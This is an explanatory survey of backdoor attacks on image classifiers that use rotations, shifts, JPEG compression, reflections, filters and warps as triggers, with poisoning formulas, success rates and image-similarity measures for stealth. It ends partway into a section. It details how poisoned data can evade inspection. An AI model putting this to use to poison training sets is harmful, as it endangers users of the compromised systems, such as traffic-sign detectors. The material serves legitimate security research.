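# Image augmentations as backdoor triggers: how combined augmentations poison training data while the images still look natural

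## Backdoor attacks, triggers and image augmentation

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in an image classifier during training. The model classifies ordinary images correctly, but when an image contains a certain feature, the trigger, it assigns a label the attacker chose in advance, the target label. Almost anything a network can detect can serve as a trigger, including a sticker, a faint pattern over the whole image, or a change to its colours or geometry. One group of attacks combines several image augmentations into a single trigger. Augmentations are the small rotations, contrast changes and similar edits that engineers routinely apply to training images. Images poisoned this way have nothing pasted on them and may pass for ordinary photographs with slightly odd colours or framing.

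### How the attack runs

The standard example of a backdoor attack uses road signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) took pictures of American traffic signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to some of the stop signs, and labelled those pictures as speed limits. They then trained a sign detector on the altered and unaltered pictures together. The network classified 90.3 per cent of stop signs with the square as speed limits, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for a network trained without the poisoned pictures. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence.

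The network learns the rule because training rewards it for fitting every label it receives. Most stop signs in the data are labeled "stop", a few are labeled "speed limit", and the yellow square is the only feature that reliably distinguishes the two groups. A victim who tests the network on clean images finds nothing wrong, since clean images never trigger the rule.

In symbols, let the clean training set be D = {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}, i = 1, …, N, where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its correct label. The attacker picks a set P of images to poison, a function T that applies the trigger, and a target label t. The victim trains on

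D′ = {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : i ∉ P} ∪ {(T(xᵢ), t) : i ∈ P}.

The injection rate is |P| / N, the poisoned share of the whole training set, which Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, call the poisoning rate. Percentages aren't always comparable between papers, because some divide by a different number. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, divide the poisoned images by the clean ones, which gives nearly the same figure at low rates. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, divide by the size of the target class, which gives a much higher figure. They poison 20 per cent of one class of traffic sign, but with 16 classes of about 1,000 images each, this is only 1.25 per cent of the training set.

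Two numbers measure an attack's success. Benign accuracy is the share of untriggered test images for which f(x) = y, where f is the trained model. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images for which f(T(x)) = t. The attacker wants both to be high, since a victim who sees accuracy drop will not deploy the model. Barni and colleagues compute attack success rate only on images whose true class is not the target class t. The formula in Abbasi and colleagues includes all test images, so even a clean model has a nonzero success rate, because some of the images already belong to t.

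The expression for D′ covers two kinds of attack, depending on what P contains. In a dirty-label attack, P holds images from other classes, which the attacker relabels as t. In a clean-label attack, P holds only images that already belong to class t, so every label in D′ is true. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* that dirty labels have a weakness, because they contradict what the picture shows. Barni and colleagues point out that, however well the attacker hides the trigger, a trainer can find such images by looking through the data, or by first running an existing classifier over it and picking out the images whose labels disagree with its predictions. Clean labels remove that clue, but the attacker has to poison more images.

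### What the attacker controls

Under the usual threat model, the attacker can only supply training data. The attacker cannot see the victim's network, choose its architecture or training settings, or alter the finished model. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) sets out a strict version, in which the attacker cannot see the rest of the training set and can add only a few images, as an insider on a data collection team might. The attacker in Barni and colleagues has slightly more access, covering part of the target class, but cannot change labels. In both cases, the attacker must later be able to put the trigger on any image the model is meant to misclassify.

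Dunnett and colleagues distinguish this data-poisoning setting from outsourced training, where the attacker runs the whole training process and returns a finished model. The original BadNets experiments assumed outsourced training. Gu and colleagues let the attacker alter the training procedure, and in some digit experiments they had to change the step size and batch size before training would converge. Dunnett and colleagues still list BadNets under data poisoning, and the patch itself requires only altered images and labels. However, the success rates reported in 2017 may not hold for an attacker who can only supply images.

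An attacker who can only alter the training data needs a trigger that leaves the poisoned images looking natural at a glance, because whoever collects or checks the dataset may look at them. The victim may also rotate, crop or recolour the images during training in ways the attacker cannot foresee, so the trigger has to work despite these changes.

Two public datasets recur in the experiments. CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 60,000 colour images in 10 equal classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each class has 5,000 training images, so a clean-label attacker with one target label can reach an injection rate of at most 10 per cent. GTSRB is a German benchmark of traffic sign photographs with classes of uneven size. Barni and colleagues used its 16 largest classes and shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images. Images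 this small show very little detail, which matters when judging claims that a poisoned image looks natural.

### Three earlier triggers

The BadNets patch replaces a few pixels in one part of the image. Besides the traffic signs, Gu and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits. They lit up a single pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner, after checking that this corner was always dark in the clean images. With the single pixel, and one digit relabelled as another, the network failed to assign the attacker's label to at most 0.09 per cent of triggered digits, and its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A patch is about the easiest feature for a convolutional network to learn, and they found filters devoted to it in the first layer of the digit classifiers. A person can spot it just as easily, because the poisoned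 sign images show a stop sign with a yellow square on it, labelled as a speed limit sign, and the same square recurs from image to image.

The blended trigger of Chen and colleagues spreads the change over the whole picture. They mix each image x with a fixed key image k:

T(x) = αk + (1 − α)x,

where the blend ratio α sets how strongly the key shows through. Their victim was a face recognition system, with around 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and as keys they tried a cartoon of Hello Kitty and a pattern of random pixel values. At α = 0.2 the cartoon was plainly visible, like a watermark, while the random pattern at the same ratio was hard to notice. The random pattern was also harder for the network to learn. With 115 poisoned images blended at 0.2, the network gave the target label to 53.74 per cent of test faces blended at the same ratio. When they raised the ratio to 0.5 for the test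 faces alone, the figure went up to 97.43 per cent. An attacker can therefore poison faintly and trigger strongly, which is convenient if people inspect the training set more closely than the images that arrive later. Someone checking this training set would find a ghostly cartoon or a slight grain, depending on the key. The labels are the bigger giveaway, because Chen and colleagues used dirty labels, and under the target person's name the checker would find the faces of many different people.

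Barni and colleagues removed that giveaway by keeping the labels correct. Their trigger for traffic signs is a sinusoidal pattern that they add to the image, T(x) = x + v, with

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf / m).

Here i is the row, j the column, m the number of columns, Δ the strength and f the frequency. The value does not depend on the row, so the pattern is a set of vertical stripes. With Δ = 20 (pixel values run from 0 to 255) and f = 6, a 32-pixel image gets six pairs of lighter and darker bands, each pair a little over five pixels wide. They chose stripes after the texture of the sign photographs obscured a plain brightness ramp, which had worked on the dark, even backgrounds of MNIST. They describe the stripes as almost but not perfectly invisible. Someone inspecting the data would see correctly labelled signs, some with faint banding that could pass for a camera fault.

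The stripes are a weaker trigger than the patch, though. Barni and colleagues often had to make them considerably stronger at test time than in training. Their more extensive results for traffic signs also average only the seven classes that were easiest to attack, so the typical success rate across all classes must be lower than the published one.

*WaNet* (2021) introduced a trigger that bends the image slightly instead of adding anything to it, and tested how well people could spot this and earlier triggers. Participants saw 25 GTSRB images mixed with poisoned versions of the same 25, and had to say which were which. They were wrong 28 per cent of the time for the bent images, and about 7 per cent of the time for the hardest to spot of the earlier triggers tested. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The participants had been told how the attack works, so an annotator looking through thousands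 of pictures without that warning would presumably catch fewer poisoned images.

### What augmentation normally does

In ordinary training, with no attacker involved, the training program applies a random change to each image it draws, such as a small rotation, flip, crop or shift in colour. It keeps the label, because a cat tilted by ten degrees is still a cat. The model f therefore trains on pairs (A(x), y), where A is a random change to an image x with label y, and the training loss goes up whenever f(A(x)) departs from y. Over many rounds, this pushes the model towards giving the same answer with and without the change. *Flareon* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2022) describes the purpose as reducing overfitting, which is when a model memorises training images instead of learning what they have in common. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) says that simple augmentations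 in practice teach invariance, meaning that the model learns to ignore the change.

An augmentation becomes a trigger when an attacker applies it, at a chosen setting, to the images to be poisoned and then hands over the data. Several attacks with similar names work differently. Rance and colleagues put the attack into the augmentation code, so the victim's dataset is clean and a malicious library alters the images during training. In the simplest of their three attacks, the trigger is also an ordinary transformation, but the library applies it during training instead of the attacker applying it beforehand. Qin and colleagues also make a small change to the augmentation code, which shifts the pixels of each class along a pattern specific to that class and leaves the labels unchanged. Xiang and colleagues target training images produced by a generative model. Their method, InvLBA, inserts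 the trigger into the latent space of the image generator Stable Diffusion (the compressed code from which it builds a picture), so the generated images carry the trigger from the start. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) uses a separate generator to produce the trigger, and augmentation only helps the trigger work.

Using an augmentation as a trigger seems self-defeating at first. Ordinary augmentation trains a model f so that f(A(x)) = y for every image x with true class y. The attacker wants f(T(x)) = t, the target class, for every image, whatever its true class. But T may be a rotation or contrast change of the kind that the victim's training teaches the model to disregard. If that training works, the trigger should not change the model's prediction.

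A single image transformation can work as a backdoor trigger in at least one simple setting. Rance and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with one transformation as the trigger and relabelled the transformed images. A 45-degree rotation and a Gaussian blur each reached a success rate of 100 per cent, and inverting the colours reached 98.96 per cent, all with benign accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of a clean model's. Turning the image upside down did slightly worse, with a success rate of 98.73 per cent and a loss of almost two points of benign accuracy. A model without a backdoor scored 10.08 per cent on the same measure, about as expected, since a tenth of the test images belong to the target class.

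These conditions favour the attacker, who controlled the augmentation code and changed the labels. Rance and colleagues augmented the training images with horizontal flips and translations, but used neither as a trigger. A viewer would also notice a picture tilted by 45 degrees or with inverted colours. The attack is harder when the change must be mild enough to look natural, or when the victim's own augmentation includes the operation the attacker has picked.

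## How one image transformation can act as a trigger

Augmentation teaches a network to ignore only the changes that appear in training. A network trained on road signs tilted by up to ten degrees has not learned to ignore a tilt of 45 degrees, which an attacker can exploit. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Just Rotate it* that a good trigger almost never occurs in clean data. Nearly all stop signs stand upright, so a rule about signs tilted by 45 degrees hardly ever conflicts with a correct label. Ordinary networks are also not invariant to rotation, so upright and tilted signs produce different internal features. Training on the poisoned labels then teaches the network to use that difference, as it did with the yellow square in BadNets.

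A year earlier, *WaNet* had ruled out this kind of trigger. It argued that rotations, shifts and changes of scale already occur in clean photographs, because people hold cameras at different angles and distances. A triggered image could therefore be identical to a clean photograph of the same scene. This objection holds for small rotations but weakens as the angle becomes rarer in clean data.

### Why the angle has to be unusual

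Wu and colleagues turn this into a small calculation. They assume that the tilt x of clean images follows a normal distribution D₀ with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The attacker rotates some images by a further β degrees, so the tilts of the poisoned images follow the same distribution centred on β, D_β. If a share ρ of the training set is poisoned, a classifier that minimises the training loss assigns the target label to an image with tilt x with probability

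p(x) = ρD_β(x) / [(1 − ρ)D₀(x) + ρD_β(x)].

Since the two distributions have the same spread, the odds simplify to

ln[p / (1 − p)] = ln[ρ / (1 − ρ)] + β(x − β/2) / σ².

The first term on the right is negative because poisoned images are rare, and it makes the target label less likely. The second term grows with the tilt. If σ is 5 degrees, a value chosen for illustration, and the injection rate is 1 per cent, a trigger angle of 15 degrees gives a p of 48 per cent at a tilt of 15 degrees and 95 per cent at 20. If the trigger angle is 45 degrees instead, p is almost 100 per cent at a tilt of 45 degrees.

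Both patterns appeared in the experiments. Triggers of 15 degrees were clearly weaker than larger ones, and a network trained on images poisoned with 15-degree rotations responded most strongly at 20 degrees. Taken literally, the formula puts the peak at 180 degrees. Wu and colleagues explain that the peak lies only slightly beyond the trigger angle because real training sets contain too few strongly tilted images for a network to learn the rule at much larger angles. When they added more random rotation to the clean training images, the peak moved to larger angles, as this explanation predicts.

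Rotation worked as a trigger at roughly the angles where an unpoisoned network's loss on rotated images had started to climb. As the angle increased, the attack went abruptly from failing to working. In one test, a 30-degree trigger failed completely, while a 50-degree trigger worked almost every time.

### BATT: one angle means the target label, smaller ones mean nothing

The calculation treats tilt as the only difference between clean and poisoned images. In practice, a network might react to any rotation, or to some side effect of rotating a digital picture. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BATT*, designed their attack so that only one setting of the transformation would activate the backdoor. They got the idea of using a transformation as the trigger from earlier work on defences, which had shown that flipping or shrinking an image at test time can disable a patch trigger.

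The attacker first chooses a transformation T, a trigger setting θ* and a range Θ of harmless settings. For rotation, Xu and colleagues set θ* to 16 degrees counterclockwise and Θ to anything from −10 to 10 degrees. For translation, θ* is a shift of six pixels to the right, and Θ runs from −3 to 3 pixels. The attacker then picks 5 per cent of the training images at random, transforms them by θ* and gives them the target label. Every remaining image gets its own random setting from Θ and keeps its correct label. In the notation used above, the victim receives

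D′ = {(T(xᵢ; θ*), t) : i ∈ P} ∪ {(T(xᵢ; θᵢ), yᵢ) : i ∉ P},

with each θᵢ drawn at random from Θ. The victim trains on this set in the usual way, and the attacker later activates the backdoor by rotating an image by 16 degrees.

The correctly labelled, slightly rotated images teach the network that rotation alone does not indicate the class. Without them, the network could assign the target label to any image that looked tilted, or to any with the slight blur that rotation leaves when software recalculates the pixels. Such a shortcut now produces errors on 95 per cent of the training set, so the network has to respond to the amount of rotation. It can place the boundary between 10 and 16 degrees, where there are no training images.

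This design requires the attacker to change more of the dataset than the injection rate indicates. On CIFAR-10, the attacker poisons 2,500 images and rotates the other 47,500. Someone who publishes a whole dataset could do that, but an insider who can only add a few pictures could not. The attacker needs no access to the victim's network or training program.

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, and compared it with several earlier attacks at the same injection rate. All images were 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives percentages.

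| Trigger | CIFAR-10: benign accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | GTSRB: benign accuracy | GTSRB: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 92.26 | 9.98 | 97.51 | 5.75 |
| Rotation by 16 degrees | 90.35 | 99.70 | 97.32 | 99.97 |
| Translation by 6 pixels | 91.74 | 99.66 | 96.77 | 99.92 |
| BadNets patch | 91.95 | 97.24 | 97.39 | 94.79 |
| Blended image | 91.62 | 84.40 | 97.53 | 85.39 |

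Rotation lowers benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly two percentage points, more than the patch or the blended image does. On GTSRB the drop is small, and the success rate stayed at 99.90 per cent or higher when Xu and colleagues tried two other target labels.

The backdoor is less selective than Xu and colleagues intended. Attack success falls as the test angle moves away from 16 degrees, but some nearby angles still activate the backdoor fairly often. They leave this problem to later work. The attack also fails when θ* is very small. The network processes an image rotated by two or three degrees much like any other, so the false label acts as noise and lowers both attack success and benign accuracy.

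Xu and colleagues also photographed real traffic signs with an iPhone held at different angles. The backdoored GTSRB network classified every photograph taken at the trigger angle as a 30 speed limit sign and the photographs at other angles correctly. Xu and colleagues do not say how many photographs they took, so the test shows that the trigger can work in photographs of real signs, but not how reliably.

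### Just Rotate it: larger angles and fewer images

Wu and colleagues' attacker adds rotated, mislabelled images to the training set and leaves the clean images unchanged. The injection rates range from 0.01 to 5 per cent across tasks, and the trigger angles are 15, 30, 45 and 90 degrees. For traffic signs, they used all 43 classes of GTSRB, with the 20 speed limit as the target label. In one version, the poisoned images are all stop signs, and the attacker wants only stop signs to be misclassified. In the other, the poisoned images come from many classes, and the trigger is meant to work on any sign.

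With only four poisoned images, an injection rate of 0.01 per cent, rotating test stop signs by 45 degrees made the network classify 69.25 per cent of them as speed limit signs. Benign accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the clean network's 97.68 per cent in every GTSRB test. To see whether the backdoor also worked on real objects, the researchers taped a phone to a stop sign, used the phone's level app to set the angle, and took 30 photographs at each trigger angle. The table shows attack success in per cent.

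| Trigger angle | Stop signs only, 0.05% poisoned: digital test | Same model: photographed stop sign | Many classes, 3% poisoned: digital test | Same model: photographed stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 65.92 | 52.22 | 71.96 | 48.88 |
| 30 degrees | 87.16 | 87.77 | 87.87 | 88.88 |
| 45 degrees | 90.00 | 94.44 | 88.87 | 96.66 |
| 90 degrees | 92.46 | 87.77 | 88.30 | 97.77 |

The attack works about as well in photographs as on the screen at the larger angles. But at 15 degrees it loses 14 to 23 points, probably because small errors in placing the sign or the camera matter more at that angle.

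In a face recognition test, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained networks on 100 people from the YouTube Faces dataset, with 100 training images each, so an injection rate of 0.01 per cent meant poisoning a single image. At 45 degrees, that image gave a success rate of 100 per cent on both networks when the trigger only had to work on one person's pictures. This result is less impressive because the success rates for one source person appear to rest on only ten test images. When the trigger had to work for everyone, poisoning ten images (0.1 per cent) gave a success rate of 94.70 per cent at 45 degrees on one network, but only 1.40 per cent at 15 degrees.

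The networks also respond to angles near the trigger angle. With a 90-degree trigger, test angles from about 75 to 110 degrees activated the GTSRB backdoor. Xu and colleagues treat this kind of spread as a defect, but it helps an attacker who has to tilt a real sign by hand. It also raises the chance that a crooked sign activates the backdoor by accident. Random rotation during the victim's training can weaken the trigger or shift the angles at which it works.

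The attack is harder to judge in object detection, because a detector has to find each object in a picture, draw a box around it and name it. Wu and colleagues cut bottles out of photographs, rotated them and pasted them into training pictures. They labelled each rotated bottle as a person in the misclassification attack, and gave it no box in the hiding attack so that the detector would learn to overlook it. When 1 per cent of the training data was poisoned for misclassification, the detector labelled about 99 per cent of rotated bottles as people at 15, 30 and 45 degrees, and 94.2 per cent at 90 degrees.

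In the hiding attack, the poisoned detector missed 94.9 per cent of bottles rotated by 90 degrees, but a clean detector missed 79.7 per cent, so the poison added only about 15 points. At 15 degrees, the poisoned detector missed 84.5 per cent and the clean one 36.4 per cent, a difference of about 48 points. The side effects were also larger at this angle. The share of upright bottles that the detector found fell from 85.7 to 67.6 per cent, which a victim might notice when testing it on bottles. Wu and colleagues also filmed a real bottle that was not in the training data. When they tilted it, one detector labelled it a person with over 80 per cent confidence, and another stopped detecting it.

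### The black corners

Rotating a square picture inside a square frame leaves four empty triangles at the corners, which standard software fills with black. Wu and colleagues point out that these triangles can act as the trigger. The attack would then be a patch attack with four patches, and a network that had learned to associate black corners with speed limit signs would score perfectly in a digital test without having learned anything about tilted signs.

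They avoid the problem by rotating a larger area of the original photograph and then cropping it to the normal size, so that real background fills the corners. The photographs of the stop sign provide a second check. In those, only the sign is tilted, not the background, and the larger trigger angles still work, so the network must have learned something from the sign itself.

Xu and colleagues do not mention the corners or explain how they fill them. Simple geometry shows how large the clue could be. When a square is rotated by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the empty share of the frame is

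1 − 2 / (1 + sin θ + cos θ).

Rotating a 32-by-32 image by 16 degrees leaves empty corners that cover 10.6 per cent of it, or about 108 pixels. At 10 degrees, the largest harmless rotation in BATT, they cover 7.3 per cent, or about 75 pixels. If the corners are black, the correctly labelled images have black corners too, so the size of the corners could identify the target label, but their presence alone could not. The same applies to translation, where a six-pixel shift leaves an empty strip across 19 per cent of the image and the harmless shifts leave at most half as much.

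BATT's random rotations are therefore only a partial control. The iPhone photographs are better evidence because a camera leaves no black triangles, and they suggest that the GTSRB network had learned the tilt of the signs. Xu and colleagues did not run this test for CIFAR-10 or for translation. Cropping from a larger original would also be difficult on CIFAR-10, because the dataset contains only the 32-by-32 images, without any surrounding background.

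The corners may help explain why two similar rotation triggers had such different success rates on GTSRB. BATT's 16-degree trigger succeeded 99.97 per cent of the time, while the 15-degree trigger of Wu and colleagues, working across many classes, succeeded only 71.96 per cent of the time. But BATT also used more poisoned images, a different network and slightly rotated clean images that sharpen the boundary, so a fair comparison would change one of these at a time.

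### Compression and reflections, using data alone

A transformation can act as a trigger without moving anything in the picture. *Everyone Can Attack* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses lossy compression, which shrinks the file when someone saves a picture as a JPEG. Compression discards information, especially about colour, that the eye is unlikely to miss. This leaves faint artefacts across the whole image that a network can learn to recognise. The trigger is T(x) = C_p(x), where C is the compression program and p its quality setting. The attacker only has to re-save some training images and change their labels.

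With 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time. When Yang and colleagues lowered the compression quality to 30, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the set, about 50 images, was enough for close to 100 per cent success. Lower quality leaves stronger artefacts, so this setting controls the strength of the trigger, as the angle does in rotation. They also tried a clean-label version, in which they compressed 10 per cent of the images in one CIFAR-10 class, or 1 per cent of the whole training set, and left the labels unchanged. At quality 30, this also came close to 100 per cent success. On the GTSRB traffic signs, with half of one class compressed, they had to lower the quality to 20 to get a similar result.

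People compress pictures all the time, which is a drawback for the attacker. WaNet's objection to rotation applies even more strongly here, because a clean image saved as a JPEG is the same as a triggered one. The CIFAR-10 and GTSRB images that Yang and colleagues used had not been through lossy compression, so their benign accuracy doesn't show how the model would treat ordinary JPEG files. The images in the face dataset CelebA are already JPEGs, and compressing them again still worked as a trigger, with 100 per cent success. A user might therefore activate the backdoor just by re-saving a photograph.

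A backdoor trained on one compression format can also be triggered by another. A CIFAR-10 model trained on JPEG triggers gave the target label to 41 per cent of images compressed with WEBP, another common format. A model trained on WEBP triggers gave it to 92 per cent of JPEG-compressed images. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to WEBP's artefacts being smaller and harder to learn, so a model that can recognise them also reacts to JPEG's coarser ones.

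Reflections are an older trigger that also leaves training to the victim. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, imitate a photograph taken through a window. They add a second picture r to the image x after passing it through a filter k:

T(x) = x + r ⊗ k.

The reflection is sharp, out of focus, or doubled as if by thick glass, depending on k. The result resembles the blended trigger described above, except that the added picture varies from image to image, so the network has to learn a general sign of reflection instead of one fixed pattern.

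Their clean-label attack poisoned 20 per cent of the target class, or between 0.57 and 3.27 per cent of the whole training set, and reached success rates from 75.16 to 91.70 per cent across five datasets. It took more preparation than re-saving a file. Starting from 5,000 candidate pictures, they repeatedly trained their own network on poisoned data, checked which reflections caused the most misclassifications, and kept the best 200. They selected the reflections using only GTSRB and reused them on the other datasets, so an attacker does not need the victim's data to choose them.

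### Filters and warps, with control of training

The remaining whole-image triggers come from work that assumes a more powerful attacker. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) used two Instagram filters as triggers while testing a tool for finding backdoors. The Nashville filter makes a picture yellowish and raises its contrast, and the Gotham filter turns it into high-contrast black and white with a bluish tint. They report a success rate of 99 per cent with no loss of accuracy. Their attacker has full access to training, but applying a filter and changing a label does not require it, and later colour-shift attacks need access only to the data.

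*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) stresses that a filter's effect on each pixel depends on the picture, while a patch adds the same content to every picture. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that models without a backdoor also change their predictions on some filtered images. Part of a filter's apparent success may therefore be ordinary error, as with the rotated bottles that a clean detector missed.

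An attacker who uses a more elaborate filter might want control of training. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, trained an image generator to make any picture look as if it had been taken at sunset. When they simply poisoned the data with these pictures, a plain purple tint was enough to produce the target label, because the sunset pictures happened to be purplish and the tint was easier to learn than the style. This is the same kind of shortcut as the black corners. To remove it, which only someone who runs the training can do, they looked for the neurons that had changed most, generated images that activated them, gave those images their correct labels and trained again, repeating the cycle until the network relied on subtler features.

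*WaNet* ran into a similar problem with its warping trigger. The attacker places a coarse grid over the image, moves each grid point by a small random amount, and smooths these movements into a field M, which gives the source position of every pixel in the new image. The attacker applies the same field to every image and limits it to positions inside the picture to avoid the empty borders that rotation leaves. Networks trained on these images reached high success rates, but a method that reconstructs triggers from a finished model showed that the networks were reacting to scattered pixel artefacts instead of the warp.

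To fix this, WaNet's attacker adds images with a different warp and the correct label. During training, each image has a 10 per cent chance of receiving the warp M and the target label, and a 20 per cent chance of receiving M plus random noise and keeping its own label. BATT's slightly rotated images serve the same purpose, but BATT adds them to the dataset before training, whereas WaNet's attacker controls the training and generates them at random as it runs. The resulting WaNet networks gave the target label to 99.55 per cent of warped CIFAR-10 images and 98.78 per cent of warped GTSRB images. When Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on GTSRB with their own choice of software and half the injection rate, its success rate fell to 67.66 per cent.

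## Why transformed images look natural, and how that is measured

The argument for using a transformation as a trigger is that the result still looks like an ordinary photograph. A slight warm tint, some extra contrast or a tilt of a few degrees could come from a different camera, different weather or editing software. In contrast, a yellow square on a stop sign looks like a foreign object, and noise and stripes break up surfaces that are normally smooth, such as sky or painted metal. *WaNet* attributes the difference to the new content that patches, stripes and reflections add, whereas a warp only moves what is already in the picture. People are better at spotting a part that doesn't belong than at noticing a small change of shape.

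*Color Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about colour, citing research which suggests that people categorise objects more by shape than by colour. A recoloured car is still obviously a car, so the correct label still fits the picture, but this doesn't show that people would fail to notice the colour.

An image can look natural and still differ visibly from its original, so naturalness does not require imperceptibility. A photograph with a warm tint may pass as an evening shot on its own, but the tint is obvious beside the untinted version. An attacker who publishes a new dataset needs only naturalness, because the people who download it have no originals to compare it with. If the attacker instead tampers with a copy of a well-known dataset, anyone with the genuine copy can compare the two.

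A program can detect a trigger that people struggle to see, and the backdoored network itself must detect any trigger that works. JPEG artefacts, for example, are hard for people to see but worked well as a trigger.

Transformed images look natural only when the transformation is mild. A picture turned by 45 degrees looks wrong, and Jiang and colleagues show that large colour shifts make photographs less realistic. Side effects, such as the black corners left by rotation, can also reveal a transformation. Even a natural-looking photograph is suspicious if its label is clearly wrong, such as a frog labelled "aeroplane".

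### Four measures of image difference

Researchers often support a claim of stealth with a number that compares the changed image with its original. The oldest measure in common use is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR. For an original r and a changed image d with N pixels, whose values run from 0 to 255,

MSE = (1/N) Σ (r(i) − d(i))²

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE).

The unit is the decibel (dB), and higher values mean that the images are closer.

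A higher PSNR does not always mean that a change is harder to see. For example, adding 10 levels to every pixel of a 32-by-32 greyscale image gives a mean squared error (MSE) of 100 and a PSNR of 10 log₁₀(650.25), or about 28.1 dB. Adding 100 levels to only a 3-by-3 patch gives an MSE of 9 × 100² / 1,024, or 87.9, and a PSNR of about 28.7 dB. PSNR therefore rates the patched image as slightly closer to the original, although the patch is far easier to see. *Image Quality Assessment Techniques Show Improved Training and Evaluation* (2017) explains that all images at the same distance from the original lie on a sphere around it and have the same MSE, but can differ widely in perceived quality.

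The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small regions of the two images on average brightness, contrast and structure, multiplies the three scores for each region, and averages the products over the image. Identical images score 1. The brightness score is (2ab + c) / (a² + b² + c), where a and b are the average brightnesses of the two regions and c is a small constant. For a region brightened from 120 to 130, this is about 0.997, and the other two scores stay at 1. The patch lowers the contrast and structure scores much more, but only in the regions that overlap it, so averaging over the whole image reduces its effect on the final score.

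LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It compares what a neural network extracts from the two images instead of their pixels. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) writes it as a weighted sum,

LPIPS(r, d) = Σⱼ wⱼ MSE(Fⱼ(r), Fⱼ(d)),

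where each Fⱼ is a normalised feature map, the network's record of where one visual feature occurs in the image. Identical images score 0. To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues drew on a collection of 484,000 human judgements. In the main test, people saw a crop of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted versions and chose the one closer to the original. The distortions included shifts in lightness and colour, changes of contrast and saturation, warps, and 308 combinations of distortions applied one after another. The test therefore covered combined edits, but it asked which version was more similar to the original, and neither version had to look like an ordinary photograph.

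Gradient Magnitude Similarity Deviation, GMSD, looks only at how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel. Xue, Mou and colleagues (2013) compute this with two small filters, hₓ and h_y, which subtract the pixels on one side of a point from those on the other, horizontally and vertically. The gradient magnitude of the original at pixel i is

m_r(i) = √[(r ⊗ hₓ)²(i) + (r ⊗ h_y)²(i)],

where ⊗ means applying the filter, and m_d(i) is the same quantity for the changed image. The similarity at each pixel is

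GMS(i) = (2 m_r(i) m_d(i) + c) / (m_r(i)² + m_d(i)² + c),

with c again a small constant. GMSD is the standard deviation of these similarities over the whole image:

GMSD = √[(1/N) Σ (GMS(i) − GMSM)²],

where GMSM is their mean. A higher value means worse quality.

Xue and colleagues chose the standard deviation because the average understates how much uneven damage bothers viewers. In their example, a noisy photograph and a blurred one had almost the same mean similarity, 0.8853 and 0.8745, but viewers rated the blurred one much worse. GMSD matched that ranking, with 0.1420 for the noisy image and a worse score of 0.1946 for the blurred one.

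GMSD also differs between the two altered copies in the worked example. The weights in each filter add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every pixel doesn't change the gradients. For the brightened copy, m_d therefore equals m_r and GMS is 1 at every pixel, which makes its standard deviation, GMSD, zero. This assumes that no pixel clips at 255 and that the program does not pad the image with black before filtering. For the patched copy, suppose that the original is plain grey. The patch creates new gradients at 24 pixels, the 5-by-5 square around it minus the centre, and GMS drops almost to 0 there. These pixels are a fraction p = 24/1,024 of the image, so GMSD is about √[p(1 − p)], or 0.15.

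Mild contrast changes also produce low GMSD scores. If an edit multiplies all gradients by 1.2, GMS at every pixel stays between about 0.984 (2.4/2.44) and 1. GMSD is the standard deviation of these values, so it cannot exceed half that range, or 0.008. This tolerance helps an attacker who wants to combine several mild edits, and one composite attack uses GMSD to tune its trigger.

The same tolerance can mislead, because brightening by 60 levels also gives a GMSD of zero if nothing clips, even though the result may look badly washed out. GMSD and SSIM were originally designed for greyscale images, as *Image Quality Assessment Techniques Show Improved Training and Evaluation* points out, so a change of hue that keeps the grey levels the same would not affect their scores. *Mean Deviation Similarity Index* (Ziaei Nafchi, Shahkolaei and colleagues, 2016) added a separate colour comparison to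 a gradient measure to capture such changes. Shifting a detailed picture by one pixel causes the opposite problem. It puts every edge out of place, so PSNR and GMSD penalise it, although few people would notice.

All four measures need the original image, so they assess imperceptibility. A viewer judges naturalness without seeing the original. Distance from the original can therefore stand in for naturalness only when small edits leave the image looking natural, and the small bright patch shows that they don't always do so.

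### Color Backdoor: a limit on visible change built into the search

Jiang and colleagues built three of these measures into the choice of trigger. Their attack adds the same shift t to every pixel p:

p′ = p + t = (p₁ + t₁, p₂ + t₂, p₃ + t₃).

The colour space determines the three components, which may be, for example, red, green and blue, or hue, saturation and brightness. The attack is dirty-label and needs access only to the training data.

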